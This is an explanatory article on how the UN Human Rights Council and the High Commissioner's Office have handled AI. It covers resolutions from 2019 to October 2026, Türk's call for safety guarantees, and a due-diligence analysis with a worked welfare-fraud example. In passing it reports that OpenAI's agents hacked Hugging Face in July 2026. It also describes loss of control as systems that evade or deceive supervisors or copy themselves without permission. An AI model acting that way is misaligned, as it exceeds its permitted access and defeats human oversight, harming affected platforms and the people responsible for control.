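# The UN Human Rights Council and AI: the human-rights case for AI safety and its limits

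## The Human Rights Council, the High Commissioner's Office and the law they apply

On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave a half-hour speech at the opening of the Human Rights Council's autumn session in Geneva. Most of it dealt with wars, repression and inequality. In a short passage on artificial intelligence, he said that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity" and called for "cast iron guarantees" of its safety, according to the transcript in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC 63* (2026).

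The Human Rights Council is a body of 47 states that adopts resolutions on human rights. Türk leads a separate institution, the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or the Office), which is the UN's human-rights secretariat. Both had worked on AI for years before the speech, mainly on privacy, discrimination, accountability and corporate conduct. A month after the speech, the Council adopted its first resolution devoted to AI. Neither institution can pass a binding law, inspect a laboratory or fine a company, so their statements about AI have effect only through the law they apply and what governments do with it.

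### Who does what

The General Assembly created the Council by resolution in 2006, according to CIVICUS's *Key highlights*, a civil-society account of the Council's June 2026 session. The Assembly elects the Council's members for three-year terms. The delegates are diplomats who speak for their governments, and this shapes what the Council produces.

A resolution passes by majority vote or by consensus, which in practice means that no member asked for a vote. Most pass by consensus. Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* counts 28 texts at the session of June and July 2026, of which the Council adopted 25 by consensus. One of the three that went to a vote extended the mandate of the investigator for Eritrea, by 23 to 6 with 17 abstentions. Consensus is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a government may let through a text it dislikes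 if the wording requires nothing of it. The same caution applies to the AI resolution of October 2026, which also passed by consensus.

When a Council resolution "requests" a report from the Office, UN staff write one, but states may ignore what a resolution "urges" them to do. In mid-2026 the Council urged states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human-rights law, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. A government that keeps such a system faces no penalty from the Council. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning that states have agreed to them and they guide conduct, but they don't bind anyone as a treaty does.

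Investigation is probably the Council's strongest tool. In July 2026, after an urgent debate on the Sudanese city of El Obeid, it told its existing fact-finding mission for Sudan to open an inquiry there. Such a mission can gather and publish evidence but cannot arrest anyone.

The Office belongs to the UN Secretariat, as Digital Watch's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* explains. It writes the reports that the Council orders and advises governments that ask for help. The High Commissioner also speaks in his own right, so Türk's warning about AI did not commit any state or express a Council position. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reported that he had won a new four-year term in July despite opposition from Russia and the United States.

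The Council also appoints unpaid independent experts, whom the UN calls "special procedures", to report on a theme or a country. On 17 June 2026, Irene Khan, then the expert on freedom of expression, presented a report on AI and the governance of the digital sphere. States responded in a debate, which GICJ, a Geneva human-rights organisation, summarised. The experts write in their own names, and the Council does not have to endorse their findings.

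The treaty bodies are separate from the Council. Each is a committee of experts that monitors a single human-rights treaty. It examines the states that have ratified the treaty and publishes how it interprets the articles. The Human Rights *Committee*, easily confused with the Human Rights *Council*, monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects life, privacy and free expression, among other rights. The Committee's members are experts who sit as individuals, while the Council's members are governments. Türk warned in his September speech that chronic underfunding endangers the treaty bodies' work.

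Finally, the Council runs the Universal Periodic Review, in which each UN member in turn answers other governments' questions about its human rights record. Those governments make recommendations, and the state under review "supports" some and "notes" the rest. In the June–July session the Council adopted the outcomes for 13 states, which had received 3,160 recommendations and supported 2,249 of them, about 71%, according to Universal Rights Group. Supporting a recommendation amounts to a public promise to carry it out. When a state does not cooperate, the Council can do little more than record the fact. In autumn 2026 it adopted a decision on Nicaragua's non-cooperation with the review, and ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a Geneva advocacy group's survey of the session, urged states to act.

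### How a subject travels through the Council

The Council's work on digital technology followed its usual procedure. In July 2023 it adopted resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights*, without a vote. Most of the text states principles, such as protecting individuals from harm by "ensuring the safety of artificial intelligence systems". Near the end, the Council asks the Office to map all the work of the UN human-rights bodies on new technologies, identify the gaps, and present the result a year later for an "interactive dialogue", a debate in which states respond to a report and question its author. It also requests a report on technology companies for mid-2025. The resolution closes with the formula that the Council "decides to remain seized of the matter", which keeps the subject on the agenda.

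The Office delivered the mapping report for the session of June and July 2024, and WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 HRC Study Guide* (2025) reproduces its summary. The UN Human Rights Council adopted the next resolution, 59/11, on 7 July 2025 under the same title as before, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). South Korea led the resolution, which passed by consensus, according to its foreign ministry's *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025). In June 2026 the Office published a further report, which built on the mapping, on what states owe people when AI is involved. The October 2026 resolution starts another round, with a Council debate in June 2027 and a report from the Office within a year, according to Swissinfo's *UN Human Rights Council in Geneva calls for safeguards on AI*.

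Each round leaves agreed wording that the next can build on and obliges governments to state a position in public. But the process is slow, and two years passed between resolutions 53/29 and 59/11. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Sixty-Second Regular Session after Adopting 28 Resolutions*, in mid-2026 the Council ordered two more studies that touch on AI, one on disinformation and one on threats to free expression, both for its 67th session. At the present pace of three sessions a year, that session will fall in early 2028, when AI companies will probably have replaced their current models several times.

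### Three duties, and a test for limiting rights

Human-rights law gives a state three duties, and the Office's June 2026 report applies all of them to AI.

The duty to *respect* means the state must not itself violate rights. Suppose a welfare agency uses a scoring system that wrongly flags families of one ethnic background as likely fraudsters, and stops their payments. The state has broken this duty even if a contractor wrote the software.

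The duty to *protect* requires the state to prevent others from violating rights. For AI, the Office says that governments must regulate developers, deployers, data brokers and infrastructure providers, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, CADE's summary of the report. A law that makes employers test their hiring software for bias would be an example.

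To *fulfil* a right, the state has to take active steps so that people can enjoy it. In resolution 53/29, the UN Human Rights Council invoked everyone's right to the benefits of scientific progress and tied it to digital literacy and closing digital divides. A government acts on this duty when it pays for internet connections and teacher training in remote schools so that pupils there can use the AI tools that city pupils already have.

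Rights also differ in whether states may limit them. A few are absolute. No state may torture anyone for any reason, so using a model to estimate how much pain a prisoner can bear under interrogation is unlawful, however many attacks it might prevent. States may limit most of the rights that AI affects day to day, including privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), an early OHCHR study of AI, dealt with profiling, automated decisions and machine learning. The right to life does not fit neatly into either group, because a state may not suspend it even in an emergency, but the Covenant forbids only "arbitrary" deprivation of life.

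To limit a right that admits limits, a state must pass a test with three parts. Take police who want to scan faces at a demonstration:

- *Legality.* A public law must authorise the scanning, in terms precise enough for people to foresee when it may happen. An internal police memo will not do.
- *Necessity.* The scanning must serve a legitimate aim that gentler means cannot achieve. A search for a man who has just fired a gun into the crowd may pass. A list of everyone who attended will not.
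- *Proportionality.* The harm to the people scanned must not outweigh the gain. If the police store the faces of 50,000 marchers for years in order to catch one pickpocket, the measure fails here, even with a clear law and a real thief.

The same test applies to what a state does in the name of AI safety. A law that barred researchers from publishing the details of a dangerous model would limit free expression, and a law that made companies search users' conversations for signs of bomb-making would limit privacy. Either law might pass the test, but the government would have to justify it, and necessity is hard to show when the danger has not yet occurred and its probability is disputed. Proportionality is hard to show for the same reason, because the government must weigh the harm the law would prevent against the harm it would do.

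### Why the treaties do not reach companies

Private companies build most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Human-rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and companies cannot ratify treaties. Council resolution 53/29 reflects this difference by referring to the "obligations" of states and the "responsibilities" of business enterprises. The term "responsibilities" comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011 and which are not a treaty. In a 2025 report to the Council on AI, its expert group on business likewise wrote that states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, while businesses have a responsibility to respect rights throughout the life of an AI system.

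The duty to protect is supposed to close the gap indirectly. The treaty obliges the state to regulate, and the state's own statute then binds the company and is enforced through courts and fines. If a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager instructions, the family has no claim against the developer under the Covenant. But the Covenant does require the government to take reasonable measures against threats to life, and if it has taken none, the family may have a human-rights complaint against the government.

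The law's effect on a company therefore depends on the state with the power to regulate it. If that state declines to regulate, the company's legal position does not change, and a state whose residents suffer the harm may have little power over a developer abroad. The largest AI companies named in The Insider's *Верховный комиссар ООН по правам человека предупредил об экзистенциальном риске от ИИ*, an account of Türk's speech, are Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. According to the same article, the Trump administration left the Council in 2025. The departure did not cancel the treaties that the United States has ratified, but it removed from the Council the government with the most direct power over these companies.

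### Present harm, catastrophe and extinction

The Council and the Office have dealt mostly with harm that is already occurring. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* summarises the June 2026 report as covering discrimination, mass surveillance, workplace monitoring and automated decisions by public authorities. Such harm has identifiable victims who can complain, and a court can examine what happened to them.

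The report's one forward-looking recommendation is that states apply the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious threat before the proof is complete, and forgo or ban AI in high-risk settings where they cannot reduce the risk enough. But the settings that the University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists are law enforcement, border management, welfare administration and military applications. These concern how authorities use AI on people, not whether a company should train a more powerful model.

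*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm to whole populations, for instance from an engineered pandemic that an AI system helped to design. *Existential risk*, a narrower term, is the chance of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Survivors of a catastrophe could still demand an inquiry and compensation, but extinction would leave nobody to complain. The usual sequence of violation, complaint and remedy is therefore no use against extinction, which can only be prevented. Informed people also disagree widely about how likely either kind of harm is, whereas a cancelled welfare payment is a harm that has already happened.

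Public statements often fail to distinguish present harms, catastrophic risks and threats to humanity's future. Türk's spokespeople said that the risks he had in mind included failures of critical infrastructure, communications and democratic institutions, according to The Insider, which cites Reuters. Such failures could be catastrophic, but most would leave humanity with a future. His Office also pointed to an incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, as a sign that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. The break-in was a present harm, and small compared with a pandemic. It matters to this debate as evidence about larger dangers, though how strong that evidence is remains debatable.

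Much of the UN human-rights system holds that existing law can govern AI if states and companies practise human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people's rights. Türk's speech represents a more demanding view, that human rights require guarantees that advanced AI is safe and red lines that states agree no system may cross. Some governments put development and access to technology first, as Egypt did when it led the October resolution with Bangladesh (El Balad's *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes its priorities). Other governments reject any UN role in governing AI. Some people who work on catastrophic risk think that it calls for explicit limits on how much risk a developer may impose, with inspectors to check them, and doubt that the language of rights can supply either.

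## What the Council has resolved on AI since 2019

The Council's work on AI grew out of its resolutions on "new and emerging digital technologies", which it has adopted every second year since 2019. AI was a minor topic in the first two and central to the third. In October 2026 a different group of governments introduced a separate resolution on AI alone.

### Studies first, 2019 to 2021

In resolution 41/11 of 2019, the Council asked its Advisory Committee, an expert panel that serves as its think tank, to report on what new technologies mean for human rights, according to *Guardrails and coordination on AI* (2023) by Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights organisation that commented on the later drafts. The Committee's 2021 report assessed the technologies' effects, described good national and regional practice, and called for a systematic review of how the UN handles the subject.

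The Council took up that last request in resolution 47/23, of 13 July 2021. Global Partners Digital traces the Office's report on technical standards to that resolution. Technical standards are specifications that engineers agree on so that products work together, and they can determine what data a device collects before legislators consider the question. By 2023 the Office had also reported on how the UN Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. The first four years therefore produced several studies but very little guidance for governments on what to do about AI.

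### The 2023 resolution

Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea led the 2023 renewal as its core group, the governments that draft a resolution and negotiate it with the others. They chose to focus on AI.

A Council resolution has two parts. The preamble gives reasons, and the numbered "operative" paragraphs contain what the Council decides or requests. In resolution 53/29, of 14 July 2023, the UN Human Rights Council gave AI one long operative paragraph, with six matters that need "particular attention" throughout a system's life:

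- protecting people from harm, by means that include safe systems, impact assessments, due diligence, remedies and human oversight;
- protecting them from discrimination, which includes auditing training data for bias;
- making systems transparent and explaining the decisions that they support, with regard to the level of risk;
- handling data lawfully, from collection to deletion;
- strengthening each state's capacity to oversee AI and enforce its rules;
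- research on keeping AI from spreading disinformation and hate speech while protecting free expression.

The Council "highlights" the importance of all six things on the list but does not say who should do them. When it "calls upon" or "urges" states to act, it at least specifies who should act. Safety appears as a single phrase in the first item. The Council did not define safety, name anyone to judge it, or set a point in development by which a system must be safe.

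The preamble lists the right to life first among the rights that new digital technologies put at risk, but a separate passage on AI does not name it. That passage names privacy, free expression, freedom of thought, equal protection, fair trial, and economic and social rights. The omission matters for the argument about catastrophe. Neither list claims to be complete, but the dangers that the Council spelled out for AI were facial recognition, profiling, synthetic images, behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals, all of them uses of a system on particular people. The Council also recorded that the effects of rapid technological change, which may come "at an exponential pace", are not fully understood. It cited this as a reason for more analysis, but not for caution in building the technology.

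Global Partners Digital thought the text a step forward overall but did not get two changes it wanted. One was a recommendation to halt or ban AI applications that are incompatible with human-rights law, which the Office had made in its 2021 report on privacy. As a compromise, the preamble states that some applications "present an unacceptable risk to human rights". That clause names no applications, although Global Partners Digital reads it as citing behavioural prediction and scoring as examples. The resolution mentions those two separately, among the uses that can carry serious risks "when used without appropriate safeguards".

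The group also regretted that the Council had not stated more explicitly that safeguards must be in place before anyone distributes or uses an AI system. The negotiators were discussing cases like a biased hiring tool, where the timing matters only somewhat because a court can still compensate rejected applicants. The explicit requirement would be needed for a system that could cause a catastrophe on its first misuse, because safeguards added afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

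### What China and India did in 2023

The official text of resolution 53/29 ends with the note "Adopted without a vote". China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, which carried an Agence France-Presse report, but the official text does not mention this.

When the Council is about to adopt a draft without a vote, a member that dislikes the text can say nothing, ask for a vote, or dissociate itself. A vote forces every other member to take sides in public. A member that dissociates itself tells the Council that it does not join the consensus but lets the text pass. According to 24 Chasa, governments usually do this when they are unhappy with a resolution but don't want to block it.

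Because China and India dissociated themselves from resolution 53/29, they can say they never agreed to it if another government quotes it in a negotiation. The resolution is unchanged and still stands as a decision of the whole Council. Dissociation does not release either state from any duty, since the text was not binding. China objected to "controversial" elements in the text without saying what they were.

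The United States took the opposite view. Its ambassador, Michèle Taylor, called the resolution a step forward for the Council. The United States left the Council less than two years later.

### A clause from New York and an order for legal work

The kind of wording that Global Partners Digital had found missing in 2023 appeared eight months later in a resolution of the General Assembly, where all UN members sit. The Assembly adopted the resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, on 21 March 2024. The United States had drafted it, and more than 120 other states had backed it. According to Scoop's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution On Artificial Intelligence*, the resolution called on states and others to "refrain from or cease" using any AI system that is "impossible" to run without breaking international human-rights law, or that creates "undue risks" for people's rights.

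This is the nearest that either body had come to a general prohibition. "Impossible" is a very high standard, because a government can nearly always name some lawful way to operate a system. Face-matching software, for example, can pick out a dissident in a crowd, but it can also find a lost child. "Undue risks" covers much more, but the phrase doesn't specify when a risk becomes undue. Both grounds also concern the *use* of a system. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it inside its own laboratory is arguably not using it in this sense, although things can go wrong there too.

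The Council's next resolution in its own series, 59/11 of 7 July 2025, mainly commissioned legal analysis. According to the Council's record, the draft had forty sponsors, at least three quarters of them European. The sponsors included all six governments from the 2023 core group, but not China, India or the United States.

The Council asked the Office to do two things, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Fifty-Ninth Regular Session after Adopting 25 Resolutions*. The first was to write a study clarifying what human-rights law requires of states, and what the Guiding Principles expect of companies, at each stage in the life of a digital technology. The Office's June 2026 report on AI, which CADE summarised, matches that request in subject and date. The second request was to convene a meeting of governments, companies, civil society and others before the Council's 64th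 session in early 2027, and to report on what they say.

Carrying out such requests depends on funding. At the same session, the Council adopted a decision on a letter of 16 June 2025 in which the High Commissioner warned that his Office could not deliver certain activities in 2025 or 2026 because the UN was short of cash. The Council expressed concern and invited him to keep it informed. A resolution that requests a report is therefore less certain to produce one than it used to be.

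### Resolutions on particular uses

Alongside the main series, the Council has adopted resolutions on narrower subjects that touch AI. In autumn 2022 it adopted resolution 51/22 on military technology. Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay proposed the draft, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (UN Human Rights Council, 2022). None of them was a Council member at the time, but any UN member may propose a draft, although only Council members can vote on it. Military AI continued to be treated separately in New York, where the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, described its responsible use as a matter for future talks in other forums, according to Scoop.

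In June 2026 forty states, again mostly European, proposed the UN Human Rights Council text *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026). The draft expressed concern that generative AI makes false material faster and cheaper to spread, which could affect elections. It encouraged states to develop tools, such as watermarks and labels, that let people tell synthetic images from real ones. It also warned governments not to use the fight against disinformation as a pretext for censorship. The study of AI and disinformation that the Council ordered that summer originated in this draft.

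One paragraph of that draft goes well beyond disinformation and repeats the General Assembly's "refrain from or cease" clause. The sponsors plainly took the clause from the Assembly's resolution, which their preamble cites. Wording usually passes from one UN body to another in this way. Neither text defines the clause's term "undue".

The Council adopted two more texts in October 2026. One urged states to protect the rights of women and girls where digital technologies are involved and to prevent gender-based violence that these technologies make easier. Swissinfo reports that this subject, too, was new to the Council and that the resolution passed by consensus. The other, adopted on 5 October, was a Chinese proposal on accessibility for older people and others. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, told the Council that it calls on countries to prioritise "safety and security", among other values,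 as they develop digital technologies, according to Xinhua's *Human Rights Council adopts China-proposed resolution on accessibility for all* (2026). He described its purpose as better access to information and communications, so "safety" here probably has little to do with the dangers of advanced models.

### The October 2026 resolution

On 6 October 2026, the Council adopted the resolution *Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights* by consensus. El Balad reports that Egypt's mission in Geneva led the consultations, and credits the resolution to Egypt, Bangladesh and a group of states from several regions. *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026), a review for the International Commission of Jurists, names Bangladesh and other Global South states as the leaders.

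Egypt and Bangladesh did not sponsor the draft of resolution 59/11, and their text starts a new line of work without replacing the older series. If that series stays on its two-year schedule, its core group will introduce the next resolution in mid-2027, when the Council is also due to debate AI under the Egyptian and Bangladeshi text. The two groups will then have to merge their work, divide it or compete.

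Press reports called both the 2023 and the 2026 resolutions the Council's first on AI, and each description is defensible. Agence France-Presse meant in 2023 that the Council had previously looked at new technologies as a whole and was now turning to the development of AI. But the title and most of the preamble of the 2023 resolution, 53/29, dealt with digital technology in general. The 2026 resolution is the first to be entirely about AI, which is what Velez means by the first resolution "focusing on the specific impact" of AI.

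Its main provisions, as Swissinfo and El Balad describe them, are these:

- *Compliance across a system's life.* AI systems must comply with international law at every stage, from manufacture to use. In 2023 the Council had only highlighted the importance of respecting rights over the same span. "Must" sounds stronger, but it is Swissinfo's word, in an article translated from German.
- *Systems that violate rights.* Swissinfo reports that any application that fails to respect human rights should be banned. If this is close to the official wording, the Council has now accepted what it refused in 2023. It may also be a reporter's shorthand for the General Assembly's clause, which is narrower and does not use the word "ban".
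- *Human oversight.* A human being must oversee any decision that involves AI. Taken literally this would cover every spam filter, so the official wording is probably more limited. The obvious case is an official who can overturn a machine's refusal of a benefit or a visa.
- *Responsibility.* States should make sure that responsibilities are clear. When a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the patient needs to know whether to pursue the hospital, the firm that sold the tool or the developer of the model inside it. The principle does not settle which of the three should pay.
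- *Legislation.* Governments should consider human rights when they write laws on AI, and should combat discrimination and other adverse effects.
- *A voice for developing countries.* All countries should be able to take part in discussions on how to regulate AI. The next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, will take up the issue.
- *Development.* Egypt lists the right to development, decent work, and cultural and linguistic diversity among the priorities. The text supports training, technical assistance and the transfer of technology to poorer countries "on agreed terms". That qualification means that the owner has to consent, which makes the provision easy for rich countries to accept.
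- *Shared infrastructure.* States, the UN and others should promote digital public goods, such as open software and data that anyone may use, and access to digital infrastructure.

Both accounts mention a Council debate and a report as follow-up, but they describe the report differently. Swissinfo says the Office will submit it within a year, while El Balad describes it as a report on the discussions and their results. This matters because a summary of what governments said in a meeting is much less substantial than a legal study like the one the Council ordered in 2025.

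In a joint assessment published by ISHR, civil-society groups welcome the Council's attention to economic, social and cultural rights and to the damage that AI can do to the environment. They also welcome the acknowledgement that countries have adopted AI unevenly, and that its development and the wealth from it are highly concentrated. Velez likewise stresses the Council's concern that a few actors should not hold all the technical capacity. But the civil-society groups regret that the Council did too little about AI surveillance and about the rights to assemble and associate, and that its language on historically marginalised groups is weak.

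Surveillance is a telling gap because it was among the main dangers in the preamble of resolution 53/29, and governments carry out much of it themselves.

### The resolution beside Türk's demand

The Council adopted the resolution 29 days after Türk asked for guarantees that advanced AI is safe. Neither Swissinfo's nor El Balad's description of the resolution mentions safety testing before release, loss of human control over an AI system, or catastrophic or existential risk. These summaries may be incomplete, and the official text may well repeat a general phrase about safe systems, like the one in resolution 53/29. But El Balad describes the aims of Egypt, the lead sponsor, at some length, and refers to AI's risks only in general terms, as something to meet with effective safeguards. Egypt would have had good reason to mention a commitment on the survival of humanity if it had obtained one.

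The reported ban on applications that fail to respect human rights comes closest to a red line. Proposed red lines for advanced AI usually limit what a system is able to do, such as help a novice make a pathogen or copy itself to other computers without permission. The kind of ban Swissinfo describes depends on whether an application violates somebody's rights. A model that can help someone make a pathogen violates nobody's rights while it sits unused on a server. The violation would occur only when someone used the model to cause a catastrophe.

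Human oversight has the same limitation. An official who reviews a welfare decision can correct a system that makes mistakes but does not evade oversight. Loss of control refers to a system that evades or deceives its supervisors, and requiring humans to supervise such a system does not give them the means to do it.

Unlike both provisions, Türk's guarantee would require a developer to show that a system is safe before building or releasing it. Under the resolution as reported, a system is acceptable until someone can show that it breaks the law. A duty to comply "from manufacture" could in principle do part of what the guarantee would, if governments took it to mean that a developer must rule out grave threats to life at the design stage. No account of the resolution suggests that they read it that way in October.

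The desire for consensus probably also played a part. A sponsor that wants a text to pass without a vote has little reason to include a disputed claim about human extinction, especially when its priorities are jobs, languages and access to technology. The next scheduled occasion is the debate in June 2027. According to El Balad, it will cover human rights and AI, building capacity, and closing the gap between countries.

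## The view that existing human-rights law can govern AI through due diligence

Türk's demand for guarantees went further than the advice his Office had given governments in June 2026. The Office told the Council that states already have duties that cover AI and should carry them out through human rights due diligence. The Council's expert group on business takes the same view, as do most of the other independent experts who have written about AI for the UN.

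### The case for using the law that exists

The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have ratified, already bans discrimination, whether a person or a computer makes the decision, so no new treaty is needed to establish that rule. Courts and committees have spent decades working out what the human-rights treaties mean. The negotiators of a new agreement on AI would have to start again, at a time when governments disagree about whether the UN should govern AI at all.

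Ethics codes are a weaker basis for governing AI than human-rights law. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights cited more than 1,000 AI-related standards and over 50 governance initiatives based on principles of ethics, responsibility or safety, and added that governments do not agree on what "AI" and "ethics" mean. A company that breaks its own ethics code usually answers only to itself, whereas courts can enforce the law, for example by ordering a welfare agency to pay a family whose payments it unlawfully cut off.

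Human-rights law also assigns responsibilities: states must regulate, companies must avoid harming people, and victims must have access to a remedy. A company that buys AI from another supplier keeps its own responsibility. The Working Group's members said in a statement carried in ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*, "Businesses cannot outsource their human rights responsibilities".

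Supporters can also cite court rulings. *AI misuse and corporate influence present ‘clear and present’ challenge* (Global Issues, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Türk listed Brazil, Britain, the United States, Thailand and Colombia as countries whose courts had recently ruled that companies can be held responsible for human-rights abuses. Those rulings concerned companies' operations, supply chains and environmental practices, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

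The Working Group cites closer cases, such as a 2023 decision by the EU's Court of Justice on the German credit-scoring firm Schufa. In another, Australians sued their government over debts that an automated scheme had wrongly claimed from welfare recipients. The Australian scheme averaged people's incomes and used no machine learning, which supports the idea that the law needs no special category for AI. But the claimants in both cases relied on ordinary law, such as data protection, rather than a UN treaty. In a state without such laws, the treaty alone gives a victim much less to rely on.

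### The Office's report of June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the Office published the study of states' obligations that the Council had ordered in resolution 59/11 the year before. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the Office stressed in the study that these obligations had received comparatively little attention.

The argument depends on joining two meanings of "due diligence". For companies it is a process for checking risks, while in international law it is an older standard of care. Under that standard, a state is not responsible for every harm that a private party causes from its territory, but it is responsible for failing to take reasonable steps against such harm. As García Salamanca explains in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the Office traces this standard to two cases. In the Trail Smelter case, arbitrators held Canada responsible for fumes that a private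 smelter sent across the border onto American land. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. Neither ruling required a finding that the state itself had caused the damage.

The same court later added, in a ruling about pulp mills discussed by the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, that a state must pass rules and also exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement". The Office relies most on the Inter-American Court's May 2025 advisory opinion on the climate emergency. That court described an "enhanced" due diligence, in which a state assesses risks comprehensively and in advance, uses the best available science, and provides for independent monitoring, transparency and remedies. The Office applies this standard to AI.

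A state's duty begins when harm is foreseeable, even if officials did not foresee it. Research on biased algorithms has been published for years, so a ministry that buys a scoring tool cannot claim that bias was unforeseeable. The Office combines this standard with the precautionary principle. García Salamanca concludes that the burden of proof effectively shifts to the state, which must show that a deployment is safe, instead of the people affected having to prove that it harmed them.

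That is a strong conclusion to draw from an advisory opinion, which does not bind states as a judgment would. The United States has never accepted the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction. The analogy with climate change also fits some AI risks better than others. Researchers have documented biased hiring and welfare systems in detail, so a ministry can draw on "the best available science" about them. But scientists disagree about how likely a future model is to escape human control. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the International Court of Justice has said that the degree of risk is always an important element in due diligence, and the degree of risk from frontier AI is disputed.

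The Office identifies four features of AI that make due diligence harder. In its view they increase a state's responsibility and do not excuse it:

- *Opacity.* Officials often cannot explain why a system produced a given result. The problem gets worse when several AI agents act on one another's outputs.
- *Scale.* A small error rate becomes thousands of wrong decisions once a ministry applies a system to a whole population.
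- *Dependence on data.* Developers collect large amounts of personal data, and their systems may pick up correlations that have no causal basis. A claimant's postcode may go along with fraud in old records without telling an investigator anything about the claimant.
- *Fragmented supply chains.* The data broker, the cloud provider, the workers who label the data and the agency that uses the system may all be in different countries. No single state then oversees the whole chain, and the labelling firm can exploit its workers without the final customer's government noticing.

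States have duties at each stage of a system's life. The accounts by García Salamanca, CADE and the University of Padova Human Rights Centre agree on the main ones:

- *Design and training.* Governments should require an assessment of the system's effects on human rights, and the assessors should consult technical experts and the communities that the system will affect.
- *Purchase.* A public body that buys AI should obtain an independent assessment and write transparency, monitoring and accountability into the contract. The Office sees a large gap here. Many countries tell public bodies to assess their impacts in general terms but have no binding rules for buying private AI systems that will run public services.
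- *Deployment.* The state should list the system in a public registry and publish the assessment. The precautionary principle may rule out deployment altogether.
- *Operation.* Independent auditors should check how the system performs in real conditions, because a single assessment before launch is not enough, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.
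- *Remedy.* People must be able to contest a decision and have a human being review it. Governments should stop companies from using excessive claims of trade secrecy to keep evidence out of court.

The Office recommends a "smart mix" of voluntary and binding measures for private companies. It says regulators should have the power to investigate and, in higher-risk settings, to order an independent audit. It names the EU's AI Act, the EU's directive on corporate due diligence and South Korea's AI law as emerging models. It also bases public participation on Article 25 of the Covenant, which protects the right to take part in public affairs. This goes further than the usual call for consultation, because on that reading a ministry that automates a benefit without consulting anyone is breaking the law.

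García Salamanca points out that the Office does not explain how anyone would enforce these duties against a state that is unwilling to carry them out or lacks the expertise. The Office closes by inviting governments to use its advisory services, but it proposes no binding way to check whether they comply.

### How due diligence works

The Guiding Principles, which the Council endorsed in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011, set out what due diligence involves for a company. The 31 principles are in three parts: the state's duty to protect, the company's responsibility to respect rights, and access to remedy. A company is responsible for harm it causes or contributes to. It should also try to prevent harm directly linked to its products or services through a business partner. A cloud provider that hosts a discriminatory scoring system may not have caused any harm itself, but it can press its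 customer to fix the system.

Due diligence has four steps. A company identifies possible harms, acts on them, tracks the results and communicates what it has done. If harm still happens, the company also has a responsibility to remedy it. The Working Group applies the same process to governments that buy AI.

Suppose a welfare agency pays benefits to 200,000 households. It wants to buy a system that scores each household for fraud and stops payments to those with high scores until an investigator has read the file.

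Before it signs a contract, the agency identifies what could go wrong and for whom. It examines the training data and asks claimants what happens to them when a payment stops. It should also estimate how many honest households the system would flag. Suppose 1% of households, or 2,000, are cheating, and the system catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of the 198,000 honest households. The vendor could fairly call that accurate, but the system would flag 5,940 honest households along with 1,600 cheating ones. Nearly four in five of the flagged households would have done nothing wrong. If the errors fall mostly on migrants or single mothers, the agency is probably discriminating as well.

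**The agency acts on the most severe harm first**, because it may not be able to deal with everything at once. Under the Guiding Principles, severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope), and whether it can be undone. The fraud system reads the financial records of all 200,000 households. This invades their privacy, but for most of them the damage is limited and the agency can delete the data. The system also stops the payments of 5,940 honest households. Some of them will miss their rent, and a back payment does not return a home to a family already evicted. The agency should therefore deal with the stopped payments first, although they affect far fewer people.

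The simplest remedy is for the agency to keep paying while an investigator reviews the file. The agency can also require bias tests and technical documentation in the contract. According to the Working Group, Chile's standard terms for public buyers already ask suppliers for statistical measures of fairness. The Working Group would let algorithmic transparency override trade secrets where the risk to rights is high. One agency has little bargaining power over a large developer, but public agencies could press developers together, as the Working Group recommends for business customers. If nothing reduces the harm enough, the agency should not buy the system.

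Once the system is running, the agency tracks its errors by counting how many flags investigators overturn and comparing the figures between groups of claimants. If the error rate for honest households rises from 3% to 5%, the number wrongly flagged rises from 5,940 to 9,900. The agency should decide before launch what figure would make it switch the system off.

In the **communication** step, the agency publishes how it handles the risks and tells claimants that software scores them. Claimants can't contest a score they don't know about, so remedies depend on this step.

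Remedy means that a household the agency wrongly cut off gets its missing payments, and compensation for consequences such as an eviction. But the family will struggle to prove what went wrong inside software it cannot inspect. Members of the Working Group told the Council in 2025 that the burden of proof should move to AI providers, according to the debate notes in Geneva Centre's *Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025). In their written report, they said it should fall on businesses and public authorities generally.

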